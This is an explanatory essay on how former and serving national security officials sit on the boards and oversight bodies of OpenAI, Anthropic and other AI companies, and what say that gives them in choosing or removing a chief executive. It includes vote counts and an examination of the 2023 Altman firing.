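# National security figures on AI company boards and their influence on who leads the company

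## What does a board do, and which national security figures help govern AI companies?

A board of directors heads a company and, among other duties, chooses its chief executive. Since 2020, several companies that build advanced AI systems have appointed people who once worked in the armed forces, intelligence or the White House to their boards or to the bodies that pick their boards. The best known is Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general and former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the United States. He joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in June 2024.

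Seven months earlier, OpenAI's previous directors had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of them lost their seats when he returned a few days later. A few votes had been enough to remove the head of the world's best-known AI company, so it matters who has those votes. Unlike a retired banker, a former general on a board raises the suspicion that he might vote in the interests of his old service, on his own initiative or under its influence. Whether he could depends first on what a director can do, what tie he still has to the state, and whether he has a vote at all.

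### Boards, managers, stockholders and advisers

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The directors meet several times a year. They hire and dismiss the chief executive, set senior officers' pay, approve big acquisitions and new issues of shares, and have a duty to watch for serious trouble. They act as a group, by vote, so a single director, even a general, cannot sign a contract for the company or give orders to its engineers.

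Management means the chief executive and the other officers, who run the company from day to day and answer to the board. Management and the board can overlap, as at OpenAI, where Altman runs the company and sits on the board. Stockholders own the company. They ordinarily elect the directors and vote on a few large questions, such as a merger, but they can remove a chief executive only through the board. Advisers have the least power, because management is free to ignore their advice. Board observers have more access than advisers because they attend board meetings, but they can't vote.

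Unusually, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each put another body above the board. At OpenAI that body is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. At Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public sale of shares, the Trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board.

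Both firms are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This lets directors consider more factors when they judge a chief executive. The extra body above each board affects the choice of chief executive more directly. A person can have considerable influence on that choice through this body without a vote on the company's own board.

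"Independent" is the term here most likely to mislead, because it concerns a director's ties to the company's management, not to a government. A director counts as independent when he or she has no tie to the company, apart from the board seat, that would interfere with judging its managers. Under the rules of Nasdaq, where Anthropic has applied to list its shares, directors are not independent if they have worked for the company in the past three years. Nor are they independent if they received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, not counting board fees and a few other exceptions.

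OpenAI lists Nakasone as an independent director, which is correct by the ordinary meaning of the term. When Anthropic (2026) announced that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke would join the Trust, it similarly described the trustees as independent of the company's management and investors. Neither statement covers independence from the US government. Independence from management can also end quickly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

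### Four kinds of tie to a state

A *former official* has left government and sits on the board as a private person, so nobody in government can order them to do anything. The remaining influences are less direct, such as friendships, habits of mind, and perhaps a security clearance (a government's permission to handle classified information) or the hope of another post. Nakasone is a former official, and his case is hard to argue about because none of these influences would show up in board minutes.

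A *serving official* holds a government post while helping to govern the company. The official has a superior in government who can give instructions and penalize the official for ignoring them. The official may also learn things in one job that they must not use in the other. The usual remedy for such conflicts of interest is recusal, which means staying out of the discussion and the vote. Recusal works well when the conflict covers a few narrow subjects, but badly when the official's government work covers the company's main business.

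A *government nominee* fills a board seat that a government has the legal right to fill. If the government can replace the director when the term ends, it does not need to persuade them of anything. The company or its owner chooses a *government-approved director*, and the government can only reject the choice. Some foreign-owned defence contractors in the United States work this way. A veto lets the government keep out people it distrusts, but gives it much less power than appointing people who will do what it wants.

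The distinction matters because public debate tends to treat the four as the same. A retired general on a board can vote and has no boss, while an official without a vote still answers to a superior, and a director whom a ministry can recall is in a different position from both. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements about the people discussed here, the company or the body above it chooses them, and no government claims a seat or a veto.

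### Who holds which post

The dates in the last column matter, since people in this small world change jobs often.

| Person | Background | Company and role | Who appointed them | Vote? | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Hurd | Former official: CIA officer, then member of Congress | OpenAI, director from 2021 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Yes, until he left | Left in mid-2023 |
| Paul Nakasone | Former official: general, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command | OpenAI, director of the Foundation and of the company | OpenAI's board in 2024; the Foundation now appoints the company's directors | Yes, on both boards | July 2026 |
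| Paul Christiano | Serving official: AI safety researcher, adviser at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre | OpenAI, director of the Foundation and observer on the company's board | OpenAI Foundation | Foundation yes, company no | September 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Former official: National Security Council, State Department, Defense Policy Board | Anthropic, trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Not on the board, but in the Trust that elects most of it | October 2026 |
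| Chris Liddell | Former official, without a security career: deputy White House chief of staff | Anthropic, director | Almost certainly the Trust | Yes | October 2026 |
| Keith Alexander | Former official: general, head of the NSA until 2014 | Amazon, director from 2020 | The board at first, then stockholders each year | Yes | May 2025 |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Former official: deputy national security adviser | Meta, director in 2025, then president and vice chairman | Meta's board | Yes until December 2025, none since | January 2026 |
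| Tahnoon bin Zayed | Serving official: national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates | G42, chairman | No published account | Yes | 2025 |

Nakasone most clearly combines a security career with a board vote. According to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*, he was already leading the Army's branch of Cyber Command, the military's organisation for fighting on computer networks, when Donald Trump picked him in 2018 to run both the NSA and all of Cyber Command. He kept both posts under Joe Biden and retired in February 2024, four months before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI named him among its directors in June 2026, and The Information still listed him as a board member in July. He has one vote among several. In the summer of 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added two directors to both boards, the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY.

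Will Hurd had a comparable background, having been a CIA officer before he entered Congress. He gave up his OpenAI board seat in the year he ran for president, and he had already left when the board fired Altman in November 2023. Nakasone had not yet joined. Any security motive for that vote would have to have come from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with links to policy research institutes.

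Christiano is the odd case, and I think the most instructive one for the definitions.

He is an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He counts as a national security figure only marginally, because his government work includes testing AI models for abilities with security implications. When the OpenAI Foundation announced him as a director in September 2026, it described him as a current senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. A footnote adds that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. As worded, the recusal applies to his government job, so it protects the government's testing from OpenAI's interests but does not keep a government's interests out of OpenAI's boardroom.

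There is little sign that anyone sent Christiano to OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he joined because of the danger that people lose control of AI systems, which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He has no vote on the company's board, but he does have one on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which can replace the company's directors.

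Richard Fontaine's power at Anthropic is also indirect. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department before he joined the Trust in June 2025. Anthropic said at the time that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. By October 2026 he was one of four trustees, with one place vacant. The newest, the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Two of the four trustees therefore have some connection to security policy, though Stubbs is best known for studying the expansion of the universe.

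Anthropic intended from the start for people with national security backgrounds to help govern the company. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists national security among the fields from which trustees should come. The rules that bind the trustees when they vote are harder to establish. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

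Chris Liddell sits on Anthropic's board, but calling him a national security figure would stretch the term. Anthropic (2026) appointed him on 13 February and described a mainly corporate career: he was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, then deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term. Anthropic did not say who had elected him, but loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had, since the stockholders' three seats already had known occupants. If that is right, Fontaine was among the trustees who could vote on Liddell's appointment.

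Board arrangements are more ordinary at the larger technology companies. Keith Alexander, who led the NSA two directors before Nakasone, has been an Amazon director since 2020, and Amazon's stockholders vote on him every year with the rest of the board. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, spent about eight months on Meta's board and then became the company's president. She probably has more daily influence as president than she had as a director, but she now works for the chief executive and no longer has a vote on who holds that job.

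Unlike the others, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is both the national security adviser of his country, the United Arab Emirates, and the chairman of an AI company. He is also a brother of the country's president. His company, G42, is based in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The state has a direct link to G42 through him. His two roles show that he has the means to influence who runs the company, but not that he has used them to install or remove a chief executive.

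### Posts without a vote

Most of the national security figures around AI companies have no formal role in choosing leaders or staff. Anthropic set up a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Its eleven members include a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting secretary of defence, two former heads of the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, and two former senators. The council helps the company find uses for its models in defence, intelligence and research, and deepen its partnerships with government, but as a body it has no power to remove anyone at the company.

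"Former officials" does not quite describe the whole council, because two members, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, were also serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Fontaine was also a council member, so he was advising management on its government business while sitting on the Trust that elects most of the directors who oversee management. Anthropic has stated that trustees hold no equity, but this overlap involves working relationships rather than money.

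OpenAI has used advisers similarly. On 2 November 2026 it named Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, senior counsellor for national security modernisation. He has no board seat, but he works with the company's leaders and with allied governments, subject to any restrictions that still apply from his time in office.

### Why the companies make these appointments

OpenAI's stated reason for choosing Nakasone was cybersecurity. OpenAI (2024) called him a leading expert in the field and put him on the board's new Safety and Security Committee. He would help protect the company from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors". OODA Loop's *OpenAI Appoints Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone to Board of Directors* quotes a further aim, to learn how AI could quickly detect and respond to cyberattacks. In Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*, Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate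 Intelligence Committee, called the appointment a "huge get" and mentioned election security and competition with China.

Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, took the opposite view the next day. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote, in a post that Roytburg (2024) reported in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*. He said there was only one reason to appoint an NSA director and called the choice "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth."

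Snowden did not name the one reason or offer evidence for it. He presumably feared that the NSA would gain access to users' conversations with ChatGPT, in which people reveal a great deal about themselves. His own leaks had shown how the agency obtained data from American technology companies. But it got that data through legal orders, which it can still use, and did not need directors on the companies' boards. A board seat would be a roundabout way to reach users' conversations, which directors do not normally handle.

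OpenAI's explanation also doesn't show why a board seat was needed. A company can get advice on cybersecurity without giving the adviser a vote, as OpenAI later did with Driscoll on national security. The seat added authority over management, through a committee that oversees safety and security, and there is a reasonable case for including someone on that committee who has spent years defending networks. Axios also noted that OpenAI was trying to reassure sceptics about safety, at a time when former senior staff such as Jan Leike were accusing it of putting speed first. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor Snowden discussed who should be chief executive.

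Anthropic has talked more about geopolitics. In welcoming Fontaine, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democratic nations need to keep the lead in responsible AI development. Daniela Amodei, its president, praised Liddell's judgement on technology, public service and governance. The advisory council also had a commercial side. In announcing it, Anthropic cited steps from the previous several months, including a $200 million partnership with the Defense Department and a set of models for national security customers. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* described the aim as deeper ties with Washington and allied governments.

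In October 2026, the Chinese financial newswire 财联社 reported in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) on the former Trump officials whom OpenAI and Anthropic had hired that year, including Liddell. It quoted Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, who said the companies know that the administration can hurt their business in many ways, from procurement to export controls, and is willing to do so. Fontaine runs the centre, so she is close to the subject. She also thought that officials who want to shape AI often have more influence inside the laboratories than outside them.

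If Anthropic made these appointments partly to win goodwill in Washington, it has had little success so far. By the end of February 2026, it had a former Trump aide on its board, a national security specialist among its trustees and a council with many former officials. It was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

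## How is the chief executive of an AI company replaced?

Anthropic may have hoped that appointing Richard Fontaine and Chris Liddell would win it goodwill in Washington, but the appointments also gave them a say in who runs the company. Paul Nakasone has a similar say at OpenAI. How much influence their votes give them depends on Delaware corporate law, each company's charter, and how many colleagues would have to agree with them.

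### Removing an officer under Delaware law

Under the usual bylaws (a company's internal rules), the board can dismiss any officer, including the chief executive, at any time, with or without a reason. The executive's contract may then entitle them to a large payment, but it does not let them keep the job.

Someone must first call a board meeting. Delaware's General Corporation Law leaves it to the bylaws to set who can call one, and they commonly give the power to the chair, the chief executive, or a certain number of directors acting together. Every director must have notice of a special meeting, including the chief executive if they sit on the board. If the organisers leave a director out, a court will usually treat the vote as void.

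Directors can more easily surprise a chief executive with a dismissal at a regular meeting, whose date the board set long before. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), directors had secretly planned to dismiss Klaassen, the chief executive, and told him at a regular meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court let the dismissal stand because directors did not have to say in advance what they would raise at a regular meeting, and because Klaassen had gone along with the change for too long to complain that they had deceived him.

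The meeting also needs a quorum, the minimum number of directors who must attend. By default this is a majority of all the seats, though the bylaws can lower it to a third. A motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it, unless the charter or bylaws require more. A tied motion fails, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On a board of seven, dismissing the chief executive takes four votes if everyone attends and three if only four directors do.

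Directors can also act without a meeting, by written consent, but every director must sign. A chief executive who sits on the board can block this by refusing to sign, so a contested dismissal needs a meeting.

Dismissing a chief executive does not remove that person from the board. Directors of a Delaware stock corporation cannot remove one another, but stockholders can remove them, ordinarily by a majority of the votes and without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms of several years, however, stockholders generally need cause, such as serious misconduct. If one class of stock elects a particular director, the holders of that class decide whether to remove that director without cause.

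Delaware courts let stockholders remove a chief executive only through the board. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), a judge struck down a bylaw that would have let them do so directly. But if stockholders replace the directors, the new board can fire the chief executive or bring back one the old board fired. To succeed, an attempt to oust a chief executive therefore needs enough votes on the board and some protection against being reversed by whoever elects the directors.

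### Anthropic's classes of stock

Anthropic splits these powers among several groups. The company had a new charter by 20 November, when it announced that it had completed its public share sale (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days earlier, sets out five classes of common stock. Only classes A and N carry any claim on profits.

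| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as ordinary owners | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | One share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors; no general vote |
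| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter account of the final prospectus, reports that the general vote fills three of the seven board seats and the Trust fills four. The founders' single share is enough to win all three general seats, so someone who bought every share on sale to the public in November could not have elected any directors.

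At least four of the seven founders must agree, however, on how to cast the Class F votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the founders as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If no majority forms, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so a deadlock among the founders would leave the decision to public shareholders. The special share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

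KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Companies once adopted staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer needs more than one annual election to replace a majority of the directors.

Accounts differ on what the Trust can do beyond choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described it as able to stop company decisions. Popular AI reported that Anthropic's October filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or setting strategy. Both can be right if the Trust works through the directors it elects. Before the listing, according to loops, Anthropic had to warn the Trust ahead of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably to give the Trust's directors time to object.

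The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving the board's nominating committee advance notice. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewal. Fontaine therefore depends on his fellow trustees every year to keep his seat. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

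### How founders and employees can resist the Trust

The Trust has a majority, four of the seven board seats, but it doesn't have full discretion over all four. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

The clearest route is through the "designated" director's seat, one of the Trust's own. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for this seat or its removal of the designated director without cause. In either case, the employees then vote on the decision.

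Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which can resist the Trust. Nasdaq normally calls for independent directors on that committee, but she can serve because it exempts "controlled companies", and the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one of them.

Conceding this one seat matters because the founders already fill three, and the designated director's support would give them four of the seven votes. The Trust is sure of only three. Neither side can be certain of a majority without that seat, and if they fight over it, the staff decide the outcome.

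When the Trust appointed the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan in April 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust's directors now made up a majority of the board. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned and left them as three of six. His seat was still vacant in late October. The six directors then were Narasimhan, the two Amodeis, Liddell, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

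The chief executive also had a casting vote. Under the certificate in force before the listing, loops wrote, he could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. It is unclear whether the new charter keeps this rule. Even if it does, the rule would do little to protect Dario Amodei from dismissal, because a tied motion to dismiss him would fail without his vote, and a vote on his own job would be a clear conflict of interest. The casting vote would be more useful to him for passing a motion of his own, such as one to dismiss another officer.

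### A vote count at Anthropic

Liddell is the director with the closest ties to a recent White House, though no evidence suggests that he wants to remove Dario Amodei as chief executive. If he did, and all six members of the late-October board were present, he would need four votes, his own and three others. If the Amodeis voted together against removal, Hastings, Narasimhan and Razavi would all have to join him. Filling the vacant seat would leave the threshold at four and give him four potential allies instead of three.

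A director would need only two allies to remove Dario Amodei as chief executive if Amodei left the room for the vote, since three is a majority of the remaining five directors. But Amodei would have no reason to leave if he expected to lose, unless the board's conflict-of-interest rules required it.

Dismissal might not be final, because Dario Amodei would still be a director and the founders could replace Razavi with someone friendlier by the next annual election. A motion to reinstate Amodei would then fail on a three-to-three tie, which the Trust could break by filling its empty seat. If that seat is the designated one, the nominating committee could contest the choice, and the employees could end up deciding who runs Anthropic.

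Fontaine would first have to influence the choice of directors, and he has one of the Trust's four votes. If the trustees choose directors by simple majority, as they choose each other, he needs two of his three colleagues to vote with him. He would still need two if the fifth trustee's place were filled, because three is also a majority of five.

With two allies, Fontaine could put new people into the three Trust seats that require no further approval. If all three voted to dismiss the chief executive, they would still need a fourth vote, either from the designated director or from someone the founders had elected. The new directors would owe their duties to the company, so Fontaine could choose people who shared his outlook but could not order them to dismiss anyone.

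Replacing the chief executive would take a trustee longer than a director, and the effort would be more visible because every change of director would be public. The trustee would need two allies in the Trust and three people willing to join the board, and would also have to persuade one existing director. The trustee's influence could last longer, though, because the founders have no vote on those three seats.

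### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025. Its chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation remained in control of the for-profit business (Taylor, 2025).

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, examines the company's new certificate of incorporation. Under the certificate, only the Foundation can appoint a director, but either the Foundation or a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove one. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

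This second power is hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the reorganisation, and Stokel-Walker gave the same figure in November 2026. A motion needs about 67% of the votes, so if all shares carry equal votes, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares, including Microsoft, would have to vote for it. On a board of ten they could remove three directors, and the Foundation would then name the replacements. Investors could therefore remove individual directors for firing a popular chief executive, but they couldn't take over the board.

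The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, helped to shape this arrangement. Before agreeing not to oppose the reorganisation, they obtained twenty concessions from OpenAI. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management. Altman and any other director who is not independent must stay off the audit, pay and nominating committees. (At Anthropic, by contrast, the president helps to run the nominating committee.) The Foundation also had a year to find a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 fits that requirement.

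The two elected state attorneys general also kept a role in OpenAI's governance. They can meet members of a Foundation committee twice a year and the company's senior executives every quarter. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of a change of control or of any deal that narrows the Foundation's rights, and must pay for experts to help them examine it. In principle, they could go to court if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining its mission. These agreements give no federal security agency a similar role.

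The agreements also preserve the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board. The computer scientist Zico Kolter leads it, and its leader must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board. The committee can demand changes to safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not profit.

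Nakasone joined this committee in 2024. It has power over what the company releases but not over who runs it. Stokel-Walker reported that under OpenAI's internal framework, a group of staff recommends safeguards and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which the committee can overrule. Repeatedly overruling Altman would make his position uncomfortable, but removing him would still require a board vote.

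### A vote count at OpenAI

OpenAI's company board has about ten members, including Nakasone and Altman. If it has exactly ten and all of them attend, dismissing Altman takes six votes, so Nakasone would need five allies. If only six directors attend, which is the default minimum for a meeting, four votes would be enough and he would need three allies. That would work only if Altman's supporters stayed away, and they would have had notice of any special meeting.

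The Foundation is another route. With one exception, the two boards had the same members when the new structure began. If the Foundation's board now consists of the same ten people plus Kolter and Christiano, Nakasone needs six allies there to form a majority of seven. This would be harder than the direct vote if his support came only from people who sit on both boards.

Kolter and Christiano can decide the outcome when the company's board splits evenly. If Nakasone and four other directors vote to remove Altman as chief executive and the remaining five, including Altman, vote against it, the motion fails. The same five can then go to the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano's votes would give them seven of twelve. The Foundation can remove one of Altman's supporters from the company's board, leaving nine directors, so that the five have a majority.

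Two people without a vote at the company could therefore decide who leads it. They would need five dual members to join them to start the process, but a divided board would have to take their views seriously.

Not For Private Gain doubted that the Foundation would use its power against the company, because nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's. If most of them are loyal mainly to the business, the group argued, the main effect of the appointment power is to protect the directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worried that the same people might find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". I find this persuasive for ordinary business, where the Foundation's board is mostly the same people meeting again, but less so for a bitter dispute over the chief executive,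 in which the members who sit on both boards would themselves be divided.

### A company with a controlling founder

These counts would mean much less at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds a majority of the stockholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta's directors have the legal power to dismiss him, but he could then vote them out and install directors who would reinstate him.

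A former security official on such a board could persuade every other director to replace the chief executive and still be overruled. Before Dina Powell McCormick left Meta's board, Zuckerberg could have reversed any vote she and the other directors took to remove him. Neither Altman nor Dario Amodei has that protection. Amodei needs three other founders to control the Class F share, which determines only three board seats.

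### Influence beyond the vote

Directors rarely dismiss a chief executive without first losing some confidence in them, and a single director can do much to cause or prevent that loss, most formally through committee work. In October 2026, Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members, Liddell and Narasimhan. Their questions to management and their reports to the other directors will affect how the board judges Dario Amodei on safety, the subject Anthropic considers most important. Hastings also has influence as lead independent director, because the person in that post normally chairs the sessions that directors hold without management.

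Expertise is a less formal source of influence. Most directors are part-time, and Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect them to oversee a laboratory with thousands of employees unless they had staff and outside experts. It is natural for directors in that position to defer to a colleague who knows the subject. If Nakasone told OpenAI's board that management had been careless about foreign spies, few of the other directors could confidently contradict him. They could hire a consultant to check, but if his judgement rested on classified knowledge, it would be harder to test because he could not lawfully show them the basis for it.

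Contacts in government add a third kind of influence. A former official may hear early that an agency distrusts the chief executive, and can tell the board how keeping him would hurt the company. If the company sells to the Pentagon or needs export licences, that could sway directors who have no interest in security policy. The former official could also save the chief executive's job by reassuring the agency. But officials can also complain about a chief executive by calling the chair, even if no one on the board used to work with them.

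No public evidence shows that Nakasone, Liddell or Fontaine has used committee work, expertise or contacts to weaken or protect a chief executive. Private companies disclose little about how their boards reach decisions, as Aprill pointed out, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think this hasn't happened. The voting rules are better documented. To remove or keep a chief executive, any of the three would need the votes of several colleagues who had their own reasons to agree. People without a board vote can also force the reversal of a valid decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors forced Altman's return within days of the board firing him.

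## Did national security ties play a part in the firing of Sam Altman?

The board that fired Altman had six members, including Altman himself. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen list the others as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Brockman chaired the board and was OpenAI's president, and Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. The other three did not work at OpenAI. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington. Soon after the firing, a writer on the forum LessWrong suggested that McCauley and Toner might have had national security reasons for it.

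### From the firing to the return

On 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The board had six members, so if any one of the four had sided with Altman and Brockman in a full vote, the result would have been a tie. Toner and McCauley therefore needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo to remove Altman.

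OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal the next day, a Friday. The board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, and it no longer had confidence in him. The announcement gave no example. Brockman lost the chairmanship and quit the company.

On Sunday the board chose Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main business partner, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, signed too. He later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

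On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo, who stayed on the board.

### The LessWrong hypothesis

The board's vague announcement left room for many theories. *The national security dimension of OpenAI's leadership*, posted on LessWrong as the crisis wound down, presents one of the few that involve the state. It argues that because AI is strategically important and OpenAI is American, the United States would not let the company operate without some kind of security oversight, and that putting people on the board would be one way to provide it. The post suggests that progress on a model such as GPT-5 may have "set off alarm bells", and that someone may have decided OpenAI needed closer supervision at once. It predicts that future supervision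 would run through Microsoft, which has dealt with security agencies for decades.

The author called it conceivable that national security ties played a part in Altman's firing, but did not claim to have shown it. Toner does have a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown, a university that sends many graduates into government, and her employer studies how new technology affects security. Neither was a secret, and OpenAI named the research centre in its own announcement of the firing. The author also acknowledged that the degree did not mean she was in the CIA.

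Another reason Toner's degree is poor evidence of an agency's plan is that many of the people in Washington who worked on AI policy had studied security or worked beside people who had. If OpenAI simply wanted a director who understood AI policy, it could easily have ended up with someone like her without any agency's involvement.

The case against McCauley was much weaker. It rested on her husband, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who played Edward Snowden in a 2016 film. Readers objected, and a week later the author conceded that the connection was "pure speculation on my part". Someone replying to the post pointed instead to McCauley's mapping company, whose founder had once run research for the Israeli air force. Links this indirect could tie almost anybody in the technology industry to an intelligence service.

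The post did not mention a more direct connection. Macau Daily Times described McCauley as a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does a great deal of work for the US armed forces. But RAND also studies health care and schools. A research job there does not make McCauley the Pentagon's representative, and Toner's job does not make her one either.

The hypothesis that national security ties played a part in Altman's firing has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, someone in government asked or encouraged directors to act. In the weak version, nobody asked, and Toner or McCauley acted because they saw advanced AI as a security problem. The weak version is more plausible because it depends only on a director's motives and not on contact with an official, but that also makes it nearly impossible to disprove.

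If either version were true, Toner or McCauley would probably have started the effort to fire Altman in response to some advance in the technology. The directors would probably have mentioned security in their private messages and conversations. They would also have had some plan to bring OpenAI under closer supervision once Altman was gone.

### Who began the effort, and who had already left

Sutskever testified about this on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not acted because it did not seem feasible. He said he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

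In 2023 Sutskever took his concerns about Altman to the three directors from outside the company. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He thought Altman should be fired. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to those three directors, in a disappearing email.

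Toner's account agrees with his. In video testimony played at the trial in May 2026, she said it started when Sutskever decided to confide in her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She also said that what Sutskever and Murati brought had materially advanced concerns the board already held, according to Field. The journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed some 90 current and former employees for her book *Empire of AI*, also placed much of the responsibility on those two, according to Fortune (2025).

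So the initiative came from the chief scientist and the chief technology officer, and the LessWrong post gave no security connection for either. Sutskever does not seem to have been under Toner's influence either. He had not dealt with her often in 2023 before they discussed Altman, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board. In October she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and discussed with Altman whether she should leave. The trouble her policy work caused on the board was therefore over her loyalty to the company.

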